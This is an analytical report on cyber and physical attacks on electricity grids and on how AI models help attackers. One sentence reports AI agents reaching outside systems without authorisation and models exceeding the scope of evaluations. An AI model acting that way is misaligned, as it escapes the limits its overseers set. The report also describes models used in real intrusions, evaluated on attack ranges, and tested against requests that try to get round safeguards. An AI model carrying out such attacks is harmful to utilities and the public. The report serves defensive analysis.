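CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attacks largely matched those of a group called Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which Western governments link to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The match covered the equipment used to break in, steal data, connect to deploy the wiper and damage one server's disks. The group was known for its interest in energy companies, but no one had publicly tied it to destructive attacks before. John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence team said its involvement would mark an escalation from long-term spying, according to Європейська правда's *У Польщі вважають, що хакери розвідки РФ причетні до кібератак на енергооб'єкти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

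ESET instead attributes DynoWiper to Sandworm, the GRU group, with medium confidence. The wiper worked much like one that Sandworm had used in Ukraine, and the attackers distributed it in a similar way. ESET also knows of no other group that has recently used wipers in the European Union. It admits that an openly destructive attack on Poland would be unusual for Sandworm, which had mostly spied there or disguised its damage as ransomware. In *ELECTRUM*, Dragos attributes the attack with moderate confidence to a group it calls ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm. Dragos also holds that group responsible for the Ukrainian attacks of 2015 and 2016.

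CERT Polska noticed the resemblance between the wipers too, but thought it too general to identify anyone. It did not rule out Sandworm's involvement.

The two attributions only partly cover the same activity. ESET attributes only the wiper, and it could not see how the attackers first got in. It suggests that another group may have prepared the access and handed it over, as it saw happen in Ukraine in 2025. CERT Polska's evidence covers more of the operation, and a wiper's general design is easy to imitate, so attribution to the FSB seems better supported. Cooperation between the two services would also fit the evidence.

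On 13 July 2026 Britain and the EU formally blamed Centre 16 of the FSB. Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, reports that Britain listed Static Tundra and Berserk Bear among the centre's other names. In its *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026), the Polish government welcomed the EU's announcement. These governments may have unpublished intelligence, but they did not explain in their announcements why they disagreed with ESET and Dragos.

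CERT Polska's August report doesn't attribute the attack on the smaller plant, but the attack came through one of the compromised wind farms, which makes a separate attacker unlikely. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* had also accused Centre 16 of sabotaging "combined heating and power plants", in the plural, a month before the second case became public.

### A British generator, July 2026

On 22 August 2026 the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to the Iranian government had shut down a British power plant for four days in July, but officials have confirmed much less.

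A government spokesperson confirmed "an incident impacting a small-scale energy generator" and said there had been no risk to the wider energy system. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, called it a cyber incident and said his department had briefed the heads of energy companies afterwards (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). The government has not named the plant or formally blamed anyone (Stan, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*). The reports of a four-day shutdown and a link to Iran come from the press.

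How the attackers got in has not been made public, and it is unclear whether they stopped the generator or the owner shut it down as a precaution. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, received no reports of power cuts connected with the attack, according to LBC's *Iranian cyber attack on power plant was "warning shot"*.

The Financial Times described the site as a peaker, a plant that runs only when demand is high. Many British peakers run for just a few hours a week, so the grid may have lost very little electricity during the four days the site was offline. The Telegraph called it the most successful attack of its kind, and a former security official told the Times that it was a warning shot from Iran. Both judgements depend on who was responsible, which the government has not said.

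### Volt Typhoon

In the American cases, intruders gained access to networks but caused no outages. Microsoft publicly identified a Chinese state-sponsored group in May 2023 and named it Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies reported that the group had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications organisations. It had kept its access to some of those networks for at least five years.

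The group typically broke in through routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways. It then used stolen passwords and the administration tools already on its victims' computers. Security software has trouble telling such an intruder from an employee because there is little or no malware to find.

One victim was a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which supplies electricity and water. Dragos, which helped with the response, found that the intruders had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days when they were discovered in late 2023. No customers lost power, but the intruders had looked for information about how the utility operated its equipment and how its grid was laid out.

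The US agencies were highly confident that Volt Typhoon was preparing to reach OT and disrupt essential services in a future crisis or war. They argued that its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying, since a small-town utility has few secrets of interest to a foreign government. China denies responsibility. There is strong evidence that the intrusions happened, but their purpose is inferred, because the group hasn't used its access to disrupt services.

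### The damage so far

The known outages from cyberattacks have been short and regional. The largest with a published customer count, in Ukraine in 2015, affected about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Accidental blackouts in Britain in 2019 and North America in 2003 affected far more people. Attackers have mostly opened breakers that crews could close again, and they have done this only in Ukraine. The Polish attackers caused no power cut, despite months of preparation at the larger heat plant. These cases are limited evidence of what a larger attack could do, particularly since Volt Typhoon has not tried to cause an outage.

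The public record is also incomplete. Ukraine has reason to keep wartime damage secret, and the shutdown at the smaller Polish plant would probably have been recorded as a maintenance error if CERT Polska had not been investigating other attacks on the same day. Cyberattacks may also have caused other brief, unexplained shutdowns.

The targets have also changed. In 2015 attackers struck the control centres of distribution companies, and in 2016 a major transmission substation. By 2025 attackers were striking unstaffed wind and solar farms, and the British case involved a small generator. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* notes that earlier incidents at such facilities had involved single sites or opportunistic break-ins, whereas the attackers in Poland struck many sites at once. Each site alone matters little to the grid, but the sites often share equipment,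 contractors and passwords, so a method that works at one may work at dozens of others.

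## How far an attack could spread

Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of any one large plant or line, so an attacker who wants a regional blackout has to cause several losses at nearly the same time. Even that may not be enough, because automatic load shedding can stop the fall in frequency. It did so in Britain in 2019, when several generators disconnected together and the grid lost far more power than its response services could cover. An attack would spread further if it overloaded other lines or disturbed voltage so badly that relays disconnected healthy equipment. The cascade could then continue without further commands from the attacker.

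An attacker could cause many losses at once by exploiting a weakness that many sites share, taking over a fleet of small devices, or making very large customers' demand swing.

### Many sites with one weakness

Suppose a grid has 30 wind farms of 40 MW each, and each has a 1% chance of breaking down on any given day. If the breakdowns are independent, five or more farms will fail on the same day less than once in 200 years. But if all 30 use the same remote-access service, an attacker with one stolen password could disconnect all 1,200 MW in a few seconds. Engineers call this a common-mode vulnerability, and reserves sized for independent failures don't cover a loss that large.

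The effect appeared by accident at the South Australian wind farms and the Virginia data centres, and the attackers in Poland exploited it through similar gateways at many sites. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a broader attack in Poland could have removed over a gigawatt of generation. The estimate assumes that the attackers had reached more sites, so it is consistent with CERT Polska's view that losing the farms actually hit would not have destabilised the grid.

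A manufacturer's ability to update its equipment remotely is another shared weakness, even if every customer chooses good passwords. On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment on the high-voltage grid. His order warns of hidden remote access, according to The Tribune's *Trump signs executive order banning foreign equipment from US grid*. The order lets the energy secretary block purchases of equipment such as transformers, control systems and large batteries, and require owners to isolate or remove installed equipment. It names no country, but NDTV Profit's *Trump Declares National Emergency, Bans Use Of Foreign Equipment* links it to fears about China. The European Commission had already barred Chinese-made inverters from publicly funded energy projects, and in 2025 there were reports that American researchers had found unlisted communication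 devices in some Chinese inverters. An unlisted device could be a back door or just poorly documented, and no one has publicly shown a manufacturer using such a device to disrupt a grid.

Buying from trusted suppliers reduces the risk that the manufacturer is hostile. It gives little protection against criminals or spies who break into a trusted manufacturer, because they could use its update service to reach all its customers.

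### Inverters, batteries and chargers

Owners and installers connect solar equipment to the internet to check its output or change its settings remotely. Raymaker's team searched internet scan data and found 66,379 solar devices that anyone online could contact, in more than 150 countries. At least 11,826 appeared to have known security flaws, although the researchers inferred this mainly from version numbers and did not test whether the flaws could be exploited. About 64% of the devices in a first scan were still exposed four months later.

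The researchers then estimated what an attacker could do with the exposed devices on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. They checked 571 devices by hand and added them to a realistic but artificial model of the island's grid, with 37 substations and a peak demand of 1,100 MW. The devices controlled 41.1 MW of solar capacity, less than 4% of the model's peak demand.

Switching off 41 MW would be a minor disturbance. The greater danger came from reactive power, which an inverter can supply or absorb as long as

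P² + Q² ≤ S²

P is the inverter's useful output, Q its reactive output and S its rated capacity. An inverter rated at 100 kilovolt-amperes and delivering 80 kilowatts (kW) can also absorb 60 kilovolt-amperes of reactive power. If an attacker cuts its useful output to zero, it can absorb 100 kilovolt-amperes. Absorbing reactive power lowers the local voltage, and the grid also loses the 80 kW of useful power.

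A program searched separately for the inverter settings that would do the most harm to each substation and each line. These settings could push 18 of the 37 substations below 80% of normal voltage, when the permitted minimum is 90%, and overload 6 of the 89 lines by up to 12%. An attacker controlling 30% of the exposed capacity could not push any substation below the permitted minimum, but one controlling 40% could.

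These results are upper limits, because they assume that the attacker controls every device at once and knows the whole grid, and because the worst cases at different substations can't all happen together. The model also leaves out load shedding and the grid's second-by-second behaviour. The effect is surprisingly large for so little capacity, so the study needs repeating with a model that includes both. But the devices are real, whereas earlier studies of this kind had usually assumed that an attacker controlled a large fleet.

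A home battery can change the balance between supply and demand by twice its rated power if it switches from discharging to charging. For a 5 kW battery that is 10 kW, so 100,000 of them could produce a 1,000 MW swing. About 143,000 car chargers of 7 kW each would have to switch on together to do the same. Hijacking so many devices one at a time would be slow, but an attacker who took over a cloud service that manages a fleet of that size could send commands to all of them. Raymaker and colleagues want manufacturers to secure these fleet portals first. There is no public case of anyone using one to black out a grid.

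### Sudden changes in demand

Researchers first studied attacks that manipulate electricity demand by looking at household appliances. Soltan, Mittal and Poor argued in 2018 that hijacked air conditioners and heaters, switched on together, could overload a grid. A year later Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied that load shedding and other protection would usually limit the damage to partial power cuts or a split in the grid. Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah found in 2022 that an attacker who chose the devices by location could still destabilise a grid with standard protection. All three studies relied on simulations. Raymaker and her co-authors estimate that the attacker would need millions of appliances.

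A data centre concentrates the same demand behind one connection. A processor's power use follows its workload, so a customer who rents many processors can make their power use rise and fall together without breaking into anything. *Bit2Watt* (2026), a study by three researchers at Zhejiang University, tested this with six graphics processors on a small bench grid that drew about 8 kW, 40% of it from simulated solar panels. The computers' power supplies absorbed much of the fast variation, but the battery backup turned some of the rest into slower distortion that reached the grid side.

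The larger results in *Bit2Watt* are simulations. In one, a 1 MW local grid supplied mostly through inverters became unstable when about 800 processors varied their power demand together. In a model of the European transmission network, a disturbance equal to 2% of demand spread in 13 stages, disconnected 1,238 lines and cut off about 81% of demand.

The Next Web's *A cloud tenant could rattle the power grid* (2026) points out that the 81% figure combines several worst-case assumptions, and that nobody has yet worked out how to keep a real fleet of rented processors synchronized. The figure is therefore not a forecast. *Rented Oscillations* (2026) argues that earlier models also left out how different customers' jobs interact, so even the size of the swing is uncertain.

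The underlying physics is less speculative. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia warned in 2025 that power swings from ordinary AI training could damage grid equipment if they matched one of the grid's natural frequencies. Data centres can smooth these swings with batteries, supercapacitors and filters, which would also weaken a deliberate attack. *Bit2Watt* found that damping, the grid's ability to make oscillations die away, helped more than extra inertia.

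### Hours or months

When an attack only opens breakers, crews can usually restore power within hours, or within days if a whole region has to restart. Some repairs could take months or years if an attack destroys large machines.

The Aurora test showed that software commands can destroy a generator. Engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory ran the test in March 2007 for the US Department of Homeland Security. They repeatedly disconnected a 2.25 MW diesel generator from the grid remotely and reconnected it while the two were out of step. Each reconnection wrenched the heavy rotor back into line with the grid, and after a few minutes the generator was smoking and ruined.

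The engineers had chosen the generator and already had access to its controls. Aurora therefore showed that such an attack was possible in principle, but it did not show that an outsider could reach the controls of many power stations or get past their protection. A much larger generator might also fail differently.

Large transformers are especially worrying because manufacturers build most of them to order, and some weigh hundreds of tonnes. In 2025 buyers typically waited two to four years for one. If a region lost a few, operators could restore power sooner than that by rerouting it, using spares and rationing demand, but the grid would have less capacity and margin for the next failure.

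The Council on Foreign Relations cites a scenario in which the loss of nine transformers causes widespread outages. The number seems to come from an unpublished FERC analysis of nine key substations, which the press reported in 2014. Even if it is right, it measures only how little equipment would have to fail in the right places at a bad moment, not whether hackers could make that equipment fail.

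### What the largest estimates assume

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, estimates that an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in losses. It considers two ways to cause such an outage: physically damaging critical equipment, or triggering a cascading failure and then preventing recovery.

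*Business Blackout*, published in 2015 by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes a more expensive scenario in which malware damages about 50 generators and blacks out 15 states and Washington, D.C. Insurance Journal gives the possible losses as up to $1 trillion, with more than $70 billion in insurance claims. The scenario was a stress test for insurers, and no attack since has come close to it.

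| Event | People or customers affected | Duration | Cost | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine cyberattack, 2015 | About 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | No estimate here | |
| North American blackout, 2003 | About 50 million people | Up to 4 days in the US | $4–10 billion (US only) | About $80–200 |
| GovAI scenario | About 100 million people | About a week | $100 billion | About $1,000 |
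| Lloyd's scenario, 2015 | 93 million people | Up to several weeks | Up to $1 trillion | Up to about $10,800 |

The costs per person are rough and not adjusted for inflation, and the 2003 figure divides American costs by everyone affected, including Canadians. GovAI's cost estimate looks plausible next to the 2003 blackout, given how much longer its outage lasts. The upper Lloyd's figure would be plausible only with far more lasting damage.

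GovAI says its scenario involves ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid, and the arithmetic supports this. The 2015 attack in Ukraine caused at most 1.35 million customer-hours of outages. A week without power for 100 million people would be 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as many.

An attacker would face several obstacles to reaching that number. The continental United States has more than 7,000 power plants on three separate grids, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, and a frequency collapse in one grid would not spread to the others. The Council on Foreign Relations says the eastern grid serves roughly half the country. If so, the attacker would have to black out more than half of that grid's customers to reach the number.

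The plants and substations also use different equipment, so intruders have to learn how each site works before they can control it. That makes it harder to start a cascade on purpose, and much harder to keep the power off for a week while thousands of staff are trying to restore it. The variety doesn't stop a cascade once it has started. The 2003 blackout spread through many kinds of equipment across eight states and Ontario.

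Protection relays make it hard for an attack to both cause a wide blackout and wreck equipment, because the disconnections that widen a blackout also protect most machines from damage. To do both, an attacker would have to disable the relays at many sites without anyone noticing. The attackers who hit Kyiv in 2016 may have tried to disable relays at one substation, but their tool didn't work.

The effects of an attack are also hard to predict. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) lists this among the reasons why cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects, along with the shortage of experts able to run sophisticated attacks at scale. GovAI found no single technical step that blocks a $100 billion attack, and similarly thinks the main limit is the ability to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets.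 The most capable states may already have that ability, but fear of retaliation gives them a strong reason not to use it outside a war.

GovAI considers an attack that causes $10 billion in damage much easier than one that causes $100 billion. The 2003 blackout, which was an accident, cost an estimated $10 billion at most. An attacker who found a grid already as weak as Ohio's was that afternoon would need far less effort than for a $100 billion attack, but would have to be ready to act while the grid was weak.

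### Sabotage in Germany

People with simple tools have recently caused more disruption to the German grid than any publicly known hacker. In September 2025 arsonists burned cables on two pylons in south-east Berlin and cut off about 50,000 customers, some for more than two days. Another arson attack in January 2026 cut off tens of thousands of households in the city, some for several days. The anarchist group Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility for the January attack, according to The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case*.

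The attacks of September 2026 hit a much larger part of the system but did less harm to customers. On 1 September attackers used homemade projectiles to short-circuit lines near the Jänschwalde coal plant in eastern Germany, and one generating unit stopped for a time. That evening a short circuit near Cologne disconnected five more units with a combined capacity of 4,200 MW. They were supplying about 3,000 MW, according to Világgazdaság's *Szabotázsakció távvezetékek ellen* (2026), a Hungarian news report. No customers lost power. The plants' owner, RWE, expected to restore 2,600 MW of capacity the next day and the rest by the weekend.

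Two days later a passer-by found more devices near Dormagen, which had caused no damage, according to The Insider's *Germany investigates new attempted sabotage at power substation*. Police were looking for a man who may have written a letter claiming several of the attacks as a protest against fossil fuels. They had not established whether he carried out the attacks or had help.

The attacks in Berlin and near Cologne had different effects mostly because of network design. The burned cables in Berlin supplied districts that had no adequate second route, so customers had to wait for repairs. Near Cologne, the attackers struck the transmission grid, and other generators across Europe made up the shortfall. Christian Rehtanz, an engineer at TU Dortmund University, called the September attacks "pinpricks". Herbert Saurugg, an Austrian expert on blackouts, thinks attackers would need to disable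 several critical components in different regions at once to start a cascade, but warned that an unrelated fault at the wrong moment could still start one.

A hacker can strike distant sites at the same moment, while a saboteur has to travel to each one and risks being seen. But a cyberattack may take months to prepare and may cause only a power cut that crews can reverse in an afternoon. Arson is easier for a small group that wants to cut off one district. Hacking has an advantage mainly for a well-resourced state that wants to hit many places at once or hide its role. An attacker can also combine the two, since physical damage is harder to repair when control room operators can't see it.

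### What limits the spread

Separating networks makes it harder for an intruder to move from one site to the next. A wind farm can send its readings to the owner without being able to contact other wind farms, and some equipment lets data travel in only one direction. Manufacturers can send an update to a few devices and wait before sending it to the rest, so that a corrupted update doesn't reach the whole fleet. Taking solar devices off the open internet would also help, but Raymaker and colleagues found that installers had caused much of the exposure, so better factory settings alone would not fix the problem.

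In the United States, NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards set mandatory security rules for the high-voltage grid. The most demanding rules apply to the control centres and substations whose loss would do the most harm. In March 2026 FERC approved a stricter standard for low-impact sites, CIP-003-11, because an attacker could hit many of them at once. Their owners must authenticate remote users, protect login details in transit and look for malicious traffic. FERC (2026) counted 1,673 affected organisations and estimated a one-time cost of about $34,000 for each small one.

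FERC also approved 11 standards that accommodate virtualisation, in which one physical machine runs several separate virtual computers. This can speed up recovery, but the virtual computers share the underlying hardware and software, so a flaw there may affect all of them. NERC had proposed letting companies decide for themselves when old equipment could not meet a requirement. FERC told NERC to write clear criteria for these exceptions, require companies to report them and keep companies anonymous in its annual summary to the commission. The standards become mandatory in mid-2028, although companies can adopt them earlier.

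The EU's network code on cybersecurity, in force since June 2024, covers organisations whose failure could disrupt electricity flows between countries. It requires regular risk assessments at European, national and company level, and stricter controls for the organisations that matter most. It also extends security requirements to their suppliers.

These rules are weakest for small devices. The CIP standards and Trump's order focus on the high-voltage grid, while rooftop inverters, home batteries and car chargers connect to local networks. A hundred thousand of these units controlled through one cloud service may be important enough to regulate like a power station, even though no single household's equipment is.

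Engineers can also limit the damage from an intrusion that succeeds. A steam turbine can have a mechanical device that shuts off the steam when the shaft spins too fast, regardless of commands from the control software. A separate relay with no network connection can stop a breaker from closing while a generator is out of step with the grid, which would block an attack like Aurora. An inverter's hardware could cap how much reactive power it absorbs, which would limit what an attacker with stolen credentials could make it do.

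Such limits have to be right when engineers install them, because changing them later means sending someone to the site. The transformer near Granada disconnected at a voltage Spain permitted, which contributed to a blackout in two countries. If that setting had been hardwired, no hacker could have changed it remotely, but neither could the owner.

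## What AI changes for attackers

AI could make it easier to bring together the many skills needed for a very large attack on a grid, because language models can explain manuals, write code and work on many networks at once. Attackers have begun to use these models against industrial equipment, but there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a power cut caused with AI's help.

### What becomes cheaper

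AI reduces the time and expertise hackers need to exploit existing weaknesses in utilities, but it has not fundamentally changed how they break in, according to specialists interviewed for *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026). Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, said that attackers might once have had to buy a controller or study its manuals before targeting it. A language model can explain the manuals for different manufacturers' devices. This weakens the protection a grid gets from having different equipment at every site.

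AI also reduces the work of writing attack tools. A program that fails usually returns an error quickly, so the model can try something else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a 2025 simulation in which a tool sometimes failed to get past a Windows security feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 switched to another known technique without a new instruction.

Third, AI saves attackers labour. A team of human hackers can explore only a few networks at once, and may abandon a small utility that takes too long. A model can keep going for as long as someone pays for it. It can also build on earlier break-ins. RAND, an American research institute, reports in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that one model saved time and money by using progress another model had already made. A utility that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may therefore make the next one easier.

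### What AI does not supply

An attacker still needs a way to reach the equipment. An AI model cannot turn a manual switch or send a command to a relay that has no network connection.

Attackers also need to know how the particular site is set up. A manual explains how a relay works, but not which line it protects or what limit the engineers chose. Much of this information is in documents on the utility's office computers, and an AI model can read stolen documents quickly, so site knowledge is a weaker barrier than physical access. But the documents may be wrong, as AEMO's simulation models of the South Australian wind farms were.

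Feedback on physical effects is the hardest thing for an attacker to obtain. A wrong guess about a turbine or a relay may have no visible effect, alert the operators or ruin the device. Researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to adapt a known attack on one PLC to another model, but experts had to supply technical context and redirect the AI when it got stuck. The final stage took more than eight hours and cost $535.74. When the researchers tried to extend the attack, they left the PLC unusable. Cybersecurity Dive, which names the AI as Claude, reports that they saw significant hurdles to doing this without human guidance.

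This barrier may weaken. The security company Kaspersky thinks industrial firms are giving public AI models so many of their engineering problems that attackers will eventually benefit from the accumulated knowledge, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). This prediction depends partly on whether AI companies train their models on such conversations.

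### Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

In August 2026 five American agencies warned of an active threat to a widely used family of PLCs made by the German company Siemens. Their advisory, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), is the strongest official evidence that attackers are using AI against industrial equipment. (DOE is the Department of Energy, and EPA the Environmental Protection Agency.)

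The attackers, whom the agencies don't name, used internet scanning services to find poorly protected PLCs exposed online. They used AI to write scripts that could read and change the data and programs on these PLCs, and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. Energy was among the six sectors they targeted most.

The agencies think the attackers were probably testing their tools on particular models of PLC and learning how the sites worked, so that they could disrupt the sites later. The attackers also wrote data to some PLCs, perhaps only as a test. The advisory contains no confirmed case of sabotage.

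The agencies also say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such tools. They give no measurements and don't explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. But the claim is plausible, because the attackers relied on public information, known flaws and freely available software, all of which language models can work well with.

Attackers do not always need AI. Since at least March 2026, a group that CISA and its partners believe is linked to Iran has attacked PLCs in American government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. According to Help Net Security, the group uses the manufacturer's own configuration software and does not exploit any software flaw.

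Attackers have also disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure. Sabin reports that the type of device the AI-generated script was written for played a key role in those attacks. But by mid-October nobody had publicly attributed them, or the British generator's shutdown, to AI, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026).

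### The Mexican water utility

The most detailed public case involves a water utility, not an electricity grid. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security recovered many of the attacker's files, and Dragos analysed those about the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

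The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. After entering the utility's office network in January, the attacker told Claude to survey it. Within hours, Claude identified a server that connected the office network to the industrial systems and classed it as a valuable target. The server's login page required a single password. Claude researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the operational controls.

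Claude also wrote the attacker's main tool, a program of 17,000 lines, and revised it whenever something failed. Another program, for controlling the compromised computers, went from a basic version to a finished one within two days. The techniques in these tools were already public. Dragos concluded that current models give attackers no new ways to attack industrial equipment, but make intruders in an office network more likely to notice that the equipment is there. Dragos has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously.

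Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a financial interest in advising customers to buy more of it. But Dragos plays down the danger in its main finding, which makes that finding more credible. The case is worrying mostly because the attacker was a thief looking for personal data, who might never have recognised an industrial server if the AI hadn't pointed it out.

### AISI's simulated networks

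The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, Cooling Tower, represents a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower industrial range in April 2026. It got stuck in the part that represents ordinary office computers, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 didn't complete the range either, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview became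 the first model to solve it, in 3 of 10 attempts. There appears to be no newer public result for an industrial range.

Cooling Tower is easier to attack than a real plant because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a research company's network, so despite its name it doesn't test attacks on power equipment. It has much stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. In December 2026 AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Six months earlier, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests on similar office networks, had found leading systems far from reliable at carrying out complete attacks.

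GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000, so money would hardly limit an attacker who wanted to try many utilities. The result matters for grids because attackers often reach control equipment through office computers, where Mythos Preview got stuck in April.

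AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test. The range had automated security software but no security staff, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the newest models could probably compromise some British office networks by themselves.

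### A test on real equipment

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, tested AI on physical equipment. It built an isolated laboratory network that represented a factory, with PLCs, a SCADA platform, a motor and a robotic arm. It gave two leading models, which it didn't name, the network's boundaries and general directions but no technical documents. Booz Allen published the findings on 6 October 2026, and InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek news report, describes them as preliminary.

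The models achieved their goals in all eight scenarios. In one run, a model needed just over 16 minutes to get from the outer defences to the control equipment. In another, a model took control of the robotic arm and moved it. A person had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect.

The SCADA test is the most relevant to a grid. One gateway already had trusted connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had found. An intruder who controlled the gateway could send commands to the PLCs and falsify the data on the operators' screens at the same time.

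Some defences held, at least for a while. One PLC initially rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented the model from starting a motor remotely. Help Net Security reports that elsewhere the models switched methods or found another route. The factory also made feedback unusually simple, because an arm either moves or doesn't, whereas the effect of opening a breaker depends on the state of the whole grid.

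### The Frenos study

Frenos, a company that sells security products to industrial operators, asked 10 AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems such as those that control water treatment and electricity distribution. The study included 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan. Sabin (2026) reported the results on 21 October in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*.

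| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| The three best, all commercial | 89.5–92.9% |
| Three others that Frenos considered among the most advanced | 17.9–31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

(Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run on their own computers.)

The models didn't have to carry out their plans on a real system or discover information about the targets, because Frenos supplied it. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that some models left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have, and either mistake could stop a real attack. Frenos said the study didn't show that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

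The gap between the most advanced models is hard to interpret. The ones that did worse may have planned badly or refused more requests, and outsiders can't check which because Frenos did not name any of the models. The 90% figure is good evidence that some models can assemble a plausible plan from information they are given, but it isn't the probability that an attack on a power station would succeed. Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one could have improved the results.

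AI agents under test reached outside systems without authorisation in 2026, and OpenAI has disclosed cases in which models exceeded the scope of outside evaluations. There appears to be no public report that any grid system was affected.

### AI for defenders

Utilities can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first. AISI tried this on a test copy of its research platform. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to find configuration errors and fixed several real problems. However, the platform runs in the cloud, where a company can usually correct a setting much faster than in a power station.

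Anthropic's Project Glasswing offers selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. It started in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and those Anthropic named were mostly large technology and finance companies. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026).

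The US government has tried to bring in smaller utilities too. An executive order of 2 June set up a central channel for infrastructure operators to work with the government and leading AI companies, including to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. S&P Global reports that the order also told agencies to help local utilities obtain AI security tools. Small utilities may gain the most from this help, because many cannot afford specialists. But the government had spent the previous year cutting resources at CISA, the agency that would lead this work, as Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) pointed out.

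AI can also help defenders study the grid itself. Argonne National Laboratory says a new model it developed with other US laboratories did grid calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can (MeriTalk, *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid*, 2026). That speed could let planners examine many more combinations of failures than the usual N−1 check covers.

AI companies also try to stop attackers from using their models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in the company's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests that tried to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper also describes closer monitoring of high-risk users. A persistent attacker still has some chance of success, because the model doesn't refuse every such request. Refusals can also obstruct utility staff, whose questions about their own equipment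 may look much like an attacker's.

Such safeguards will matter less if open-weight models catch up, because people who run a model themselves can remove its restrictions. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027, since AISI estimates that they lag by four to six months. The weak open-weight scores in the Frenos study may therefore soon be out of date.

### Why industrial equipment is slow to patch

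AI speeds up finding flaws much more than fixing them. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Few power stations could do that, because updating a controller may mean stopping the equipment it runs, and a faulty update could itself cause an outage. The advisory on Siemens PLCs urges owners to install critical patches as soon as possible, but to test every update first.

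Some equipment is too old to support modern security. In an April 2026 survey by Booz Allen (2026), 56% of respondents named such systems as a main obstacle to stricter access controls for OT, more than chose any other obstacle. Unexpected traffic, such as a security scan, can also disrupt industrial equipment, so an AI agent probing hundreds of sites could cause an outage by accident.

Organisations are connecting grid equipment and introducing AI faster than they can put consistent security controls in place, according to a presentation summarised by the Internet Security Alliance (2026), an American industry group.

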